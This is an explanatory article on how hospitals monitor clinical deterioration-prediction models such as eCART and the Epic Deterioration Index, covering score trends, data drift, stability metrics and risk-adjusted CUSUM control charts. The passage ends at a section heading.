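# Reviewing AI outputs over time to protect monitored patients

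## What a monitoring model reports over a patient's stay, and how it fails

A monitoring model is a computer program that repeatedly estimates, during a hospital stay, how likely a patient is to develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), have a cardiac arrest, need an unplanned move to intensive care, or die. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) note in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* that up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate in these ways, and that late responses are associated with longer stays and more deaths. Hospitals use monitoring models in the hope of responding sooner.

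Each time the model runs, it produces a risk score for one patient at one moment. The scores from a single stay form a sequence, called the course of the score, which lasts hours or days. A much longer sequence covers the months or years the hospital uses the model, during which its patients, equipment and care practices change. Errors can appear in either sequence, and an error that is obvious in one may not show up in the other. This is the main reason people who want to protect patients disagree about what to watch.

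### From measurement to alert

A monitoring model receives data at irregular intervals. Nurses record vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure every few hours, and more often for sicker patients. Laboratory results are available only for tests that someone ordered, and staff write notes when they have time. Most of the models discussed here use vital signs, laboratory values and nursing observations. TREWS, a sepsis alert system at Johns Hopkins, also uses clinical notes, according to Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025) in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

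Models differ in when they recompute a patient's score. eCART, a deterioration model from the company AgileMD, does so whenever it receives a new entry from the patient's record. Its current version, eCARTv5, takes 97 inputs. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 74 sets of observations per stay when the model ran live in 21 US hospitals. The Epic Deterioration Index, which the records company Epic Systems supplies with its software, recomputes every 15 minutes.

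Each new score needs a value for every input, and at any given moment most of those values are old. Models usually carry the last value forward. eCARTv5 does this for nearly everything, but lets blood gas and lactate results expire after 24 hours, because doctors tend to order those tests only for patients who are already getting worse. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for a hospital in Wigan, England, that rounds all times to the nearest hour and carries values forward. It fills most of the remaining gaps with values from similar patients. Where a test is missing for most patients, it uses a normal result, on the assumption that nobody saw a need for the test. A risk score therefore combines recent measurements, old ones and guesses, and the displayed number does not show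 how much of each went into it.

An alert threshold is the score at which a monitoring model alerts staff. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of the Epic index, which runs from 0 to 100, at Stanford Hospital. A score of 65 triggers an alert to the patient's nurse and physician, who then meet briefly and work through a checklist. The hospital wanted a lead time, the time between an alert and the event, of 6 to 18 hours. A score that hovers near the threshold may cross it several times in a day, and each crossing, up or down, is called a flip. The hospital chose 65 based on a validation study in which about one alert in five was correct and the alerts caught about one event in five, so staff had to expect many false alarms and missed events.

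### Points and learned weights

The oldest scores can be calculated without a computer. One is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), from Britain's Royal College of Physicians. In its revised edition, NEWS2, a nurse gives each of six vital signs 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and adds them up. A patient with 3 points for fast breathing, 2 for low oxygen and 2 for low blood pressure has a total of 7, the threshold for an emergency response.

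A machine-learning score takes its weights from the records of past patients. The Epic index is a form of logistic regression, which multiplies each of 31 measures by a weight and converts the sum into a risk. Epic had not made the details public when Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*. eCARTv5 uses gradient boosting, in which an algorithm builds a long series of small decision trees, each meant to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Two of its most influential inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours, which neither NEWS nor the Epic index uses. The drawback is that nobody can tell which vital sign raised a score by looking at the trees, as anyone can when a NEWS total rises from 4 to 7.

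Edelson and colleagues set six scores side by side on 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses of the Yale New Haven system between 2019 and 2023. In 16,693 of those stays the patient went straight from an ordinary ward to intensive care or died on the ward. Their totals for eCART, at a high-risk threshold of 97 out of 100, fill in a table of counts from which two of the basic measures of accuracy follow:

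| Stays | Patient deteriorated | Patient did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 97 | 12,711 | 33,971 | 46,682 |
| Score stayed below 97 | 3,982 | 312,262 | 316,244 |
| Total | 16,693 | 346,233 | 362,926 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flagged (12,711 of 16,693, or 76%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who had the event (12,711 of 46,682, or 27%). Both depend on whether one counts stays or single scores. In the table, a stay counts as correctly flagged if the score reached 97 at any time before the event, even days before. When Edelson and colleagues instead sampled single scores and checked whether an event followed within 24 hours, the same model at the same threshold had a sensitivity of 42.5% and a positive predictive value of 23.3%. A hospital comparing two reports on one model needs to know which unit each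 used.

Both measures also change with the threshold, unlike discrimination, which is how well the scores rank patients who will have the event above those who will not. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

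A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match how often the event happens, so that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, because halving every predicted risk doesn't change the ranking. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which will understate the risk in a hospital where 20% do. In live use, eCARTv5 was well calibrated at low scores but understated the risk at high scores, where alerts occur.

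The comparison below used thresholds that gave every score about the same false alarm rate as NEWS at 7. MEWS is an older, simpler points score, and the Rothman Index is a commercial score.

| Score | AUROC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 13.9% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
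| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 16.7% | 64.9% | 5 hours |

(The paper's abstract gives 0.831 for NEWS, but its detailed results give that figure for NEWS2.) A score that a nurse can add up on paper did better than two commercial models. The lead times are somewhat suspect because Edelson and colleagues entered zero hours for every event that a score missed. The Rothman Index missed more than half, so its median had to be zero however early its successful alerts came. The one hour for the Epic index is largely due to the same effect.

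There are also reasons for caution about eCART's first place. The lead author is affiliated with AgileMD. The team calculated eCART's scores afterwards from stored records, whereas the Epic and Rothman scores were generated live from the data available at the time. Staff who saw those live scores may have acted on them and changed the outcome. Stored records also favour a model because people have by then corrected and backdated entries. *DEPLOYR*, a report on twelve models that predict laboratory results, found AUROCs several percentage points lower in silent running (on live data, with the output hidden from staff) than on past records. The drop looks smaller for eCARTv5. Churpek and colleagues computed scores both ways for 162,335 stays and got AUROCs of 0.817 live and 0.825 afterwards, a difference far too small to erase eCART's lead over NEWS.

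Later work supports part of the ranking. In the live test by Churpek and colleagues, on 205,946 admissions, eCARTv5 reached 0.828, NEWS 0.767 and MEWS 0.709. These figures are lower than at Yale but the order is the same, though the two research teams overlap heavily. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies of the Epic index and arrived at 0.79, with individual results between 0.63 and 0.85. Two thirds of the pooled patients are from the Yale study, so this result is only partly independent. In two earlier studies, at the University of Michigan and at Vanderbilt, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS. The evidence favours eCART over NEWS fairly firmly, but it does not show that machine learning in general outperforms points-based scores.

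### One patient, and then eleven thousand

Joshi and colleagues print the course of the score for one patient who deteriorated twice. Their model is a Cox model, a standard tool for predicting when an event will happen. It takes the patient's hazard, the risk of the event at each moment, to be

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + …),

where h₀ is a baseline that all patients share, each x is a measurement that the model updates as the stay goes on, and each β is a weight learned from past stays. The risk score derives from the weighted sum inside the brackets. It has no unit, and it is not a percentage. Some of the inputs are lowest and highest values over the past 12 hours, and one is the change in NEWS2 over that time, so the score responds to worsening as well as to a bad state. The team set an amber alert at 50 and a red alert at 80. Both are strict: a score of about 20 would have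 matched NEWS2 at 7.

In the 24 hours before the patient's first crisis, the model's score climbed gradually, crossing the amber line increasingly often. The first red alert came less than 12 hours before the transfer to intensive care. After the transfer, the score fell back to amber levels. Several days later it rose again to a persistent red alert, and the patient died within 36 hours. NEWS2 had reached 7 before the transfer, but it stayed below 7 from the transfer up to and including the time of death.

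The authors chose this patient as an illustration and call the case representative, but their own totals make that hard to accept. In the first three months of live testing, red alerts caught 14% of 86 events and amber alerts 20%, while NEWS2 at a threshold of 7 caught 38%. In this stay, the new model warned twice and NEWS2 only once, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. The new model's advantage is fewer false alarms, since 60% of its red alerts were right, against 16% of the NEWS2 alerts. The fall in the middle of the curve is also ambiguous. The authors take it as a sign that the patient had stabilised for a time, and the patient may have. But intensive care treatment can also hold up blood pressure and oxygen while the illness continues, and the curve would look much the same.

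The same paper also shows a decline over a longer time scale, which could not have been seen in any single patient's chart. When Joshi and colleagues extended the evaluation from January to September 2025, to 11,048 patients, the positive predictive value of red alerts fell from 60% to 39%, and that of amber alerts from 45% to 29%. They describe performance as consistent because the model continued to outperform NEWS2, but a doctor who answered a red alert in the later months was much more likely to find a false alarm.

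The cause of the fall is less clear. The first figure rests on few events, so it may have been high by chance. The share of patients who deteriorated also fell from 3.3% to 2.8%, which lowers positive predictive value even if the model is as good as before. The most useful evidence is that the figure for NEWS2, whose rules nobody had changed, fell from 16% to 11%, about the same proportional drop. This suggests that the cause is more likely to lie in the patients or the records than in the new model. The hospital could make this comparison only because it ran the old score alongside the model.

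### Faults and the traces they leave

Drift is a change in a model's performance over time. Several of the faults that endanger patients do not look like the slow decay that hospitals tend to picture.

When a data feed breaks, the inputs become wrong at once. For example, a laboratory interface may stop sending results, or a device may start reporting in a different unit. Guan and colleagues class missing and corrupted inputs as triggers of "hard" failure, in which a single bad value can produce a confident wrong prediction, as opposed to "soft" failure, which is a gradual decline. Carrying old values forward can hide the break. If potassium results stop arriving, a model that reuses the last one keeps producing plausible scores, and the only sign of the fault is that the potassium value stops changing.

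Data can also go stale even when every cable is working. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded every output of BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in the intensive care unit of Bern's University Hospital. As the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, the predicted risk fell, even in patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours. That fall would look like recovery on the screen, and clinicians at the bedside had no way to see the pattern. They had noticed a burst of alarms on arrival, which the log confirmed. The first hour after admission accounted for 16.5% of all alarms, and these were about as frequent for patients who stayed stable as for those who later got worse. The hospital now withholds alerts during that hour. Faults like these recur across patients' stays,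 but they may not change any monthly average because they are present from the model's first day in use.

Patients and clinical practice usually change gradually, although an epidemic can change them within weeks. The population may grow older or younger, the disease may become more common, or a new guideline may alter which patients receive the diagnosis that the model predicts. Calibration often worsens first. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which discrimination held steady while the predicted risks diverged from the actual ones. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use and found calibration drift in all of them, often before any detectable change in discrimination. All four belonged to one organisation, and the paper does not identify them, so it is hard to tell how widely the result applies.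 If it does apply elsewhere, a hospital that tracks only AUROC will detect the drift late.

If a model serves one group of patients badly, a chart of its overall accuracy over time may stay flat and look reassuring. The fault shows only when the figures are split by group or site. At Yale's second-smallest campus, which had the oldest patients and the highest death rate, the Epic index had an AUROC of 0.727, against 0.808 overall. That campus supplied 3% of the stays, so its result barely affects the overall figure. Patel and colleagues collected figures for the Epic Sepsis Model, a separate product, that ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single network.

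Software updates cause an abrupt change in a model's output on a known date. Retraining on new data can make a model lose what it had learned about rare conditions or small groups, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting, and the average then hides the change. An update can also change the scale. The high-risk threshold was 35 in the older eCARTv2 and is 97 in eCARTv5, whose average live score in one large health system was 53. Even though the new version is the better model, a hospital that installed it and kept the old threshold would send out alerts for patients with average scores.

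These different traces lead to four proposals for what to watch. Clinicians can follow each patient's score over time, with the help of stability measures, and distrust a score whose changes do not fit the patient's condition. Analysts can compare past scores with outcome labels, which record whether the predicted event happened, and chart the model's accuracy over months with methods such as CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until their sum crosses a limit. Without waiting for outcomes, engineers can test the model's inputs and outputs for data shift, which is a change in the patients, measurements or records that reach the model. Hospitals can judge the model by what happens to patients once it is in use, such as whether treatment starts sooner and fewer die.

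## The case for clinicians reading the course of the score

Following each patient's score can help that patient during the current stay, whereas a monthly accuracy report comes out after the patient has gone home or died. The report also averages over thousands of stays, so a model can look accurate overall and still be badly wrong about one person. A nurse or doctor who doubts a score can act without waiting for an outcome label, by taking the blood pressure again, checking when the last blood test came back, or treating the patient regardless of the score.

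This works only if clinicians have evidence that the model lacks, and they do. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (Weissman, 2022) reports interviews with 15 nurses, physicians and other prescribers at the University of Pennsylvania about a hypothetical sepsis alert. One nurse gave the example of a patient whose heart rate is 120 because they are getting out of bed for the first time in two weeks. The model receives the heart rate but not the reason for it, which the nurse can see.

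The opposite error, a reassuring number for a sick patient, is more dangerous. *Be Really Careful about That* (Butler, Doubleday and colleagues, 2025) quotes a physician on a hospital that discharged a patient whose oxygen level looked perfect. The clinician in charge did not know the patient was on extra oxygen, which anyone standing by the bed would probably have noticed.

Hospitals need this kind of judgement even when the model works as intended, because many alerts are false and someone has to look at each patient to find out which alerts matter. Clinicians can also notice faults that affect every patient, as the staff in Bern did with the alarms on arrival.

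Clinicians have reason to read the whole course of the score, not just the latest number, because the same number can mean different things. A score of 60 out of 100 may belong to a frail patient who has been at 60 all week or to one who was at 20 last night. A nurse told Butler and colleagues that existing conditions inflate some patients' scores, which makes a single score a poor guide to which patients a response team should visit. Trends may also improve the prediction itself, but the case for showing them to clinicians doesn't depend on that.

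### What clinicians ask to see

Butler and colleagues showed prototype displays of eCART scores to seven physicians and eight nurses or nurse practitioners, and interviewed each for about an hour. The first displays had separate scores for problems such as sepsis and breathing failure. After seven interviews, the team switched to one general score and added more ways of showing change over time.

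The participants thought a score was most useful for deciding whom to see first, and for that they wanted to know whether it was rising or falling. One physician would give less attention to a high score that was falling than to one that was rising. Another, in an emergency department, wanted the trend so they could tell the admitting doctor what level of care a patient would need. How far back the display should go depends on the setting. One physician suggested about 72 hours for intensive care and about 8 for the emergency department, which is only one opinion but fits how long patients stay in each place.

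Several people worried about what information the score takes into account. One asked whether the model used only the last recorded level of consciousness. A physician who had given fluid to a patient with low blood pressure asked, "How does it know what I did?" Butler and colleagues take such questions as a sign that some clinicians do not understand prediction models well. That seems a little unfair to the physician, because a model that works from measurements can reflect a treatment only after somebody has measured its effects.

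Weissman found a similar wish for trends, but mostly in the measurements (temperature, heart rate, laboratory values). One prescriber complained of having to scroll through the record to see how a white cell count had changed. The distinction matters for design because clinicians can see from the course of a score that something has changed, while the courses of the measurements help to explain what.

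Both studies collected opinions from people who were looking at mock-ups or imagining an alert. They cannot show that a trend display leads to better decisions, and some of the opinions may be unsafe to act on. In Bern, for instance, the score could fall without the patient improving, simply because the laboratory results were old.

### A working display and a small test

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, a web-based tool in use at several Chinese hospitals that shows a patient's predicted risk as a curve over successive visits. In early interviews, clinicians had rejected models that gave a static score because it lacked the "narrative context" of the disease. They wanted to check how the patient had reached their present state. The team therefore dropped the simpler models it had been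 considering and chose one that accounts for the time between visits.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) note a related complaint in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, which is that systems often flag cases that clinicians find irrelevant or already know about. The score alone doesn't help a doctor in that position. With AICare, the doctor can point to any visit on the curve and see the risk and the main measurements on that date. The screen also lists the factors that most influenced the prediction, compares the patient with others, and gives a short summary written by a language model.

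Sixteen clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics took part in the test. Each assessed ten real, anonymised cases, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same kind of record and no prediction. Nine began with AICare and seven without it, to balance out any effect of practice or fatigue. The kidney specialists estimated the risk that a dialysis patient would die within a year, and the obstetricians estimated the risk of premature birth in women carrying more than one baby. The researchers deliberately included cases that the model had got wrong.

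| Measure | With AICare | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 41.6 | 47.5 | 0.02 |
| Confidence in the assessment (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.29 | 0.02 |
| Correct assessments (8 clinicians) | 72.5% | 62.5% | 0.62 |
| Time per case (12 clinicians) | 118 seconds | 113 seconds | 0.77 |

(The last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if AICare had no effect.)

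The clinicians found the work easier and felt surer of their answers, but there is no good evidence that the answers were better. This is awkward for a safety check, because extra confidence helps only if the judgement is right. The accuracy figure comes from eight clinicians and ten cases, and the model alone was right on eight of those cases. Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among the five more experienced clinicians and fell from 73% to 60% among the three less experienced ones. Either change could easily be due to chance.

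The comparison Zhu and colleagues chose is a larger problem for this argument. The clinicians without AICare had no prediction, so the study can't separate the effect of the curve from the effect of having a score, a list of factors and a written summary. Participants rated the curve highest, at 83 out of 100, but the other features scored 81, 78 and 77. Some found the curve "messy" when it had several measurements laid over it. AICare covers clinic visits, whereas a ward nurse has to read a curve that changes within hours, while other patients wait.

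The study does contain one good example of a clinician catching an error. A chief physician saw that the written summary listed digestive disease as a concern when the patient's record showed none. She found the mistake by comparing the summary with the record, and the shape of the curve would not have revealed it.

### Patterns worth questioning

A reviewer can look for more than a rising score. Certain patterns deserve a check, although each also has an innocent explanation. The support for them ranges from interviews and one benchmark to reasoning about how the models work.

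Clinicians most often bring up cases where the score contradicts the bedside picture. Besides the nurse's example of the first walk, a resident in Zhu and colleagues' study noted that the model cannot detect swelling or a subtle change in a patient's mental state. A physician in the Butler interviews described a patient with a heart rate of 84 whose haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, had dropped from nine to six in a day. NEWS would give that normal heart rate no points, but it worried the physician because a heart should beat much faster after losing that much blood.

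These are accounts of what clinicians know, and nobody in the interviews measured how often they are right when they disagree with a model. Hospitals buy monitoring models to find patients who look well but are not, and the models can't help those patients if staff dismiss the score whenever a patient looks fine. A better response is to find out which measurement is driving the score and repeat it. A nurse told Weissman that prescribers on the night shift sometimes never see the patient, and thought that an alert would be most useful to them. But those prescribers are also the least able to tell when an alert is wrong, because they can't compare it with how the patient looks.

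A score may instead stay high after treatment has worked. The physician who asked how the score could account for the fluid would rather recheck the blood pressure after 15 and 30 minutes and look at the patient's colour. That is an opinion, but the way some models handle time supports it. eCARTv5 uses the lowest blood pressure from the past 24 hours, so a low reading at 8 in the morning remains an input until the next day, even if the pressure is normal by 9. Age and chronic illness can keep a score high for the whole stay. But a score can also stay high because the patient is still in danger, so the reviewer has to look at current measurements before discounting it.

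The concern about flat scores is an inference from how models reuse old values. It is normal for a score to stay flat between two rounds of vital signs. A flat score is more suspicious after nurses have entered new readings that differ from the old ones, because those readings may not be reaching the model. To check this, clinicians need the time of each input, which a display of the score alone leaves out. One physician in the Butler study liked the idea of greying out laboratory results more than 18 or 24 hours old, which would at least make stale inputs visible.

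A jump with no new data is a warning for similar reasons, and this claim also rests on reasoning. Some jumps come from the model's rules. An old lactate result may expire, as in eCARTv5, and an extreme reading drops out of the calculation once it is older than the model's lookback period. Somebody may also have corrected an earlier entry. If none of these applies, the reviewer should suspect a software change or a mix-up in the records. Checking neighbouring patients helps because if several scores moved at the same moment, the cause is unlikely to be medical, and the reviewer should call whoever runs the system.

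### Measuring how steady a score is

In *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025) built CAREBench, a benchmark that measures how steady a model's scores are as well as how accurate. They argue that a score that swings back and forth without new clinical evidence loses its readers' trust and adds to alarm fatigue. Two models with similar AUROCs can produce very different curves for the same patient, and the usual accuracy figures do not show this difference.

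Their main measure is the average steepness of the curve over short intervals:

L = (1/N) · Σ |f(t) − f(t′)| / |t − t′|

Here f(t) is the risk score, from 0 to 1, that the model gives using only the data available up to time t. The sum runs over all N pairs of times t and t′ that are no more than 10 minutes apart. The team chose 10 minutes with clinical experts because a large swing within that time would be medically implausible. A lower L means a steadier score. The second measure is the number of flips, with the alert threshold set at 0.5. Both measures cover between half an hour and four hours on either side of a chosen moment in the stay.

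The two measures are easiest to understand from invented scores at 10-minute intervals:

| Patient | 0 min | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min | Flips | L (per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 3 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.80 |

For patient A, the three changes are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. They average 0.0133 per 10 minutes, or 0.08 per hour. The alert comes on once and stays on. Patient B's scores have almost the same average as patient A's, but the alert comes on, goes off and comes on again, and the curve is about ten times as steep. Patients C and D show why Keoliya and colleagues need both measures. C's score barely moves, but it sits on the threshold, so staff would get the same on-and-off alert as for B. D's score swings widely without setting off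 an alert, so only someone looking at the curve would notice anything odd.

The benchmark has six tasks, which use past records from three public collections of American hospital data. The team compared six models. Two, XGBoost and a random forest, were sets of decision trees that used summary figures for the 30 most common measurements. Two more, Mamba and GPT-2, were small neural networks that the team trained on the records. The fifth, a variant of GPT-2, forecast the next entries in the record and then calculated a risk from them. The sixth was Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose language model that received the record as text and output a risk, with no training on the tasks. To trace each curve, the team added or removed measurements at the end of a record and recomputed the score.

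| Task | Looks ahead | Patients with the event | L: Qwen3 | L: least steady other model | Flips: Qwen3 | Flips: most by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerously high potassium | 1 hour | 4.0% | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Dangerously low blood sugar | 1 hour | 5.9% | 0.25 | 0.03 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| New fast heart rate, low blood pressure or low oxygen | 1.5 hours | 13.2% | 0.16 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
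| Sepsis | 1.5 hours | 3.6% | 0.14 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 6 hours | 9.0% | 0.16 | 0.06 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Death in hospital | 12 hours | 12.5% | 0.30 | 0.03 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The language model, Qwen3, was the least steady on every task and had the most flips on four of the six. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of figures. The table above uses the detailed results in the appendix, while the main text gives 10.67 for high potassium, 11.68 for low blood sugar and 1.37 for intensive care transfer. The 1.37 is exactly the appendix's flip count for that task, so it looks like a copying mistake, and the appendix is probably the safer source. In the appendix, the gap between Qwen3 and the next worst model ranges from about 1.5 to 13 times, so the paper's claim of a tenfold difference across all tasks is too strong.

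The result also concerns one model from April 2025, which the team ran with its reasoning mode off and with some randomness in its answers. Some of the jitter may therefore be unrelated to the patient, since the same record submitted twice could produce two different risk scores. The tree models were more likely to produce steady scores because one new reading hardly changes a summary of 30 measurements.

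Steadiness was a poor guide to accuracy, and a reviewer who trusted smooth scores over jumpy ones would have preferred a less accurate model. When predicting death, Qwen3 was the least steady model and also the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.861. Its access to the patient's latest radiology report, when there was one, may have helped. The forecasting variant of GPT-2 had an almost perfectly smooth curve on the same task and the lowest AUROC of the six models, at 0.711.

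A program that gives every patient a score of 0.3 at every moment has an L of zero and never flips, but it is useless because it cannot tell a dying patient from a healthy one. Keoliya and colleagues guard against this by reporting AUROC and other measures of accuracy next to stability, and the constant score would fail with an AUROC of 0.5. Developers can also train a model to give a smoother curve. Accuracy figures offer less protection against this, because smoothing may delay an alert by an hour without changing the AUROC much.

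The flip counts depend heavily on the threshold. A well-calibrated score for an event that happens to 4% of patients would seldom reach 0.5, so a hospital would set its alert threshold much lower, where the number of flips could be quite different. The stability figures also tend to be worse where measurements are taken more often, so figures from hospitals that measure at different rates aren't directly comparable.

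The more basic limitation, which the authors acknowledge, is that L doesn't account for real changes in the patient. If someone starts to bleed heavily and the score goes from 0.2 to 0.8 in ten minutes, it is rising at 3.6 per hour, far steeper than anything in patient B's curve, but the model should respond that way. To judge whether that particular jump was right, a reviewer has to know what happened to the patient during those ten minutes, because an accuracy figure averaged over thousands of patients doesn't settle it.

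## The case for charting accuracy against patients' outcomes

A clinician at the bedside may notice that a score is wrong for one patient, but can hardly notice that a model's predicted risks are wrong on average. If a nurse looks after 20 patients in a month, each with a predicted 10% risk of deterioration, about two should deteriorate if the model is right and about four if the true risk is double. Either number could easily come up by chance in both cases. An analyst who has the outcomes of several thousand stays can tell which risk is correct.

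Supporters of this kind of monitoring see a model as one more hospital process, like heart surgery or a laboratory test, whose results vary from week to week. Hospitals already employ people who can judge when such variation has become a problem. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) propose that hospitals set up units to monitor AI with the charts that quality departments have long used to monitor care. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. They argue that no study can validate a model once and for all, because patients, measurements and treatments differ between hospitals and change over time.

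The main reason to chart accuracy against patients' outcomes is that the outcome is what the model predicts. A broken laboratory feed, an ageing population and a new treatment guideline leave different traces in the data, but if any of them makes the predictions worse, a comparison with outcomes can show it, even if nobody thought to look for that cause. The comparison also measures the size of the error. However, reviewers have to wait for the outcomes and trust the records of them. Treatment given in response to an alert can also prevent the event, which makes a correct alert look false.

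### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that separate ordinary variation from a real change. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical model that forecasts a patient's blood pressure. The manufacturer might specify that 95% of forecasts fall within 5 mmHg of the true value. One miss in 20 is then expected, and quality specialists call it common-cause variation. If the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure and the forecasts start to miss more often, the extra misses are special-cause variation, and somebody should investigate.

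The simplest type, the Shewhart chart, tests each point on its own. It is good at catching a single wild result, but a small, lasting change can stay inside the limits for a long time. A CUSUM accumulates deviations, so a run of small ones adds up. At the 30th patient in a simulation, Feng and colleagues changed the relation between a model's inputs and the blood pressure it predicted, and their CUSUM crossed its limit at the 35th. The simulated model had only two inputs and the change was large, so a hospital shouldn't expect such fast detection on a ward.

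The choice of measure also affects how often an analyst can add a point to the chart. An analyst can calculate the error of a blood pressure forecast for every patient. AUROC needs a batch of patients because it compares those who had the event with those who did not. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the event. In the Yale comparison of six scores, under 5% of stays ended in deterioration, and at that rate it takes more than 2,000 stays to collect 100 events. A small hospital might wait months for each point on an AUROC chart, but it can update a CUSUM of single outcomes after every discharge.

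### A CUSUM that allows for each patient's risk

A plain count of bad outcomes is misleading if some patients were sicker to begin with. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, studied this problem using records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. Trainee surgeons there had the easier cases, and when an operation ran into serious trouble, a consultant took over and any death went on the consultant's record. The trainees' patients had a death rate of 2.5%, against 6.6% overall, and on an ordinary CUSUM chart the trainees looked much better than their colleagues.

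Their solution makes the size of each step depend on the patient's predicted risk. The chart starts at zero, and after each patient it moves to

X(new) = max(0, X(old) + W),

where the step W is

W = ln(R / (1 − p + R·p)) if the patient had the event,

W = ln(1 / (1 − p + R·p)) if the patient did not.

Here p is the predicted risk, and R is the change in the odds that the chart should detect. Statisticians often choose R = 2, a doubling of the odds. The step measures how much better the outcome fits the changed odds than the predicted ones.

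A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. Doubling the odds gives 2 to 9, which is a risk of 18.2%. An event is therefore 1.82 times as likely if the odds have doubled, and when one occurs, the chart rises by the natural logarithm of 1.82, which is 0.598. The chance of no event is 81.8% instead of 90%, or 0.909 times as high. The logarithm of 0.909 is −0.095, so the chart falls by 0.095 when the patient has no event.

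The steps are different for patients at other risks, as in this invented run of six:

| Patient | Predicted risk | Event | Step | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | Yes | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2% | No | −0.02 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 50% | Yes | +0.29 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 50% | No | −0.41 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 2% | Yes | +0.67 | 1.13 |

The chart hardly moves when a patient with a low predicted risk stays well, because that is the expected outcome. If that patient deteriorates, the chart rises more than twice as far as it would if a patient with a predicted risk of 50% deteriorated.

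If every patient has a risk of 10% and the model is right, one patient in ten adds 0.598 and the other nine each subtract 0.095. The average change is 0.10 × 0.598 − 0.90 × 0.095, or about −0.026 per patient, so the chart keeps falling back to zero. If the true odds are twice what the model predicts, the average change becomes 0.182 × 0.598 − 0.818 × 0.095, or about +0.031, and the chart rises. At that rate it reaches a limit of 3 after roughly 100 patients. The true average number of patients is somewhat lower, because the chart can't go below zero and so stays there when a run of patients without events comes first. With a predicted risk of 3%, which is closer to the rate at which ward patients deteriorate, the same calculation gives about 280 patients.

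The floor at zero also helps keep past good results from hiding a later rise in deaths. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared the CUSUM with a chart popular among surgeons, which plots a running total of expected minus observed deaths and has no floor. A surgeon with a long run of good results builds up credit on that chart, and later deaths must use up the credit before the chart shows a problem. In one simulation, with an expected death rate of 10%, six patients in a row died shortly before the 100th operation. At the 100th patient, the CUSUM was over its limit in every run, while the running total was over its limit in only 32% of runs. A model that has overestimated risk for two years would build up similar credit on a running total.

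Steiner and colleagues tested surgeons by comparing their patients' outcomes with the risks a formula predicted. A hospital can use the same arithmetic to test a monitoring model, taking p from the model itself, but a signal is then harder to interpret. If more patients deteriorate than the model predicted, the model may have begun to underestimate risk, or the care may have got worse. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent assessor with clinical knowledge examine the deaths behind a signal. That advice seems even more necessary here, because a hospital that simply recalibrated its model after every signal could end up treating worse care as normal.

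### How high to set the limit

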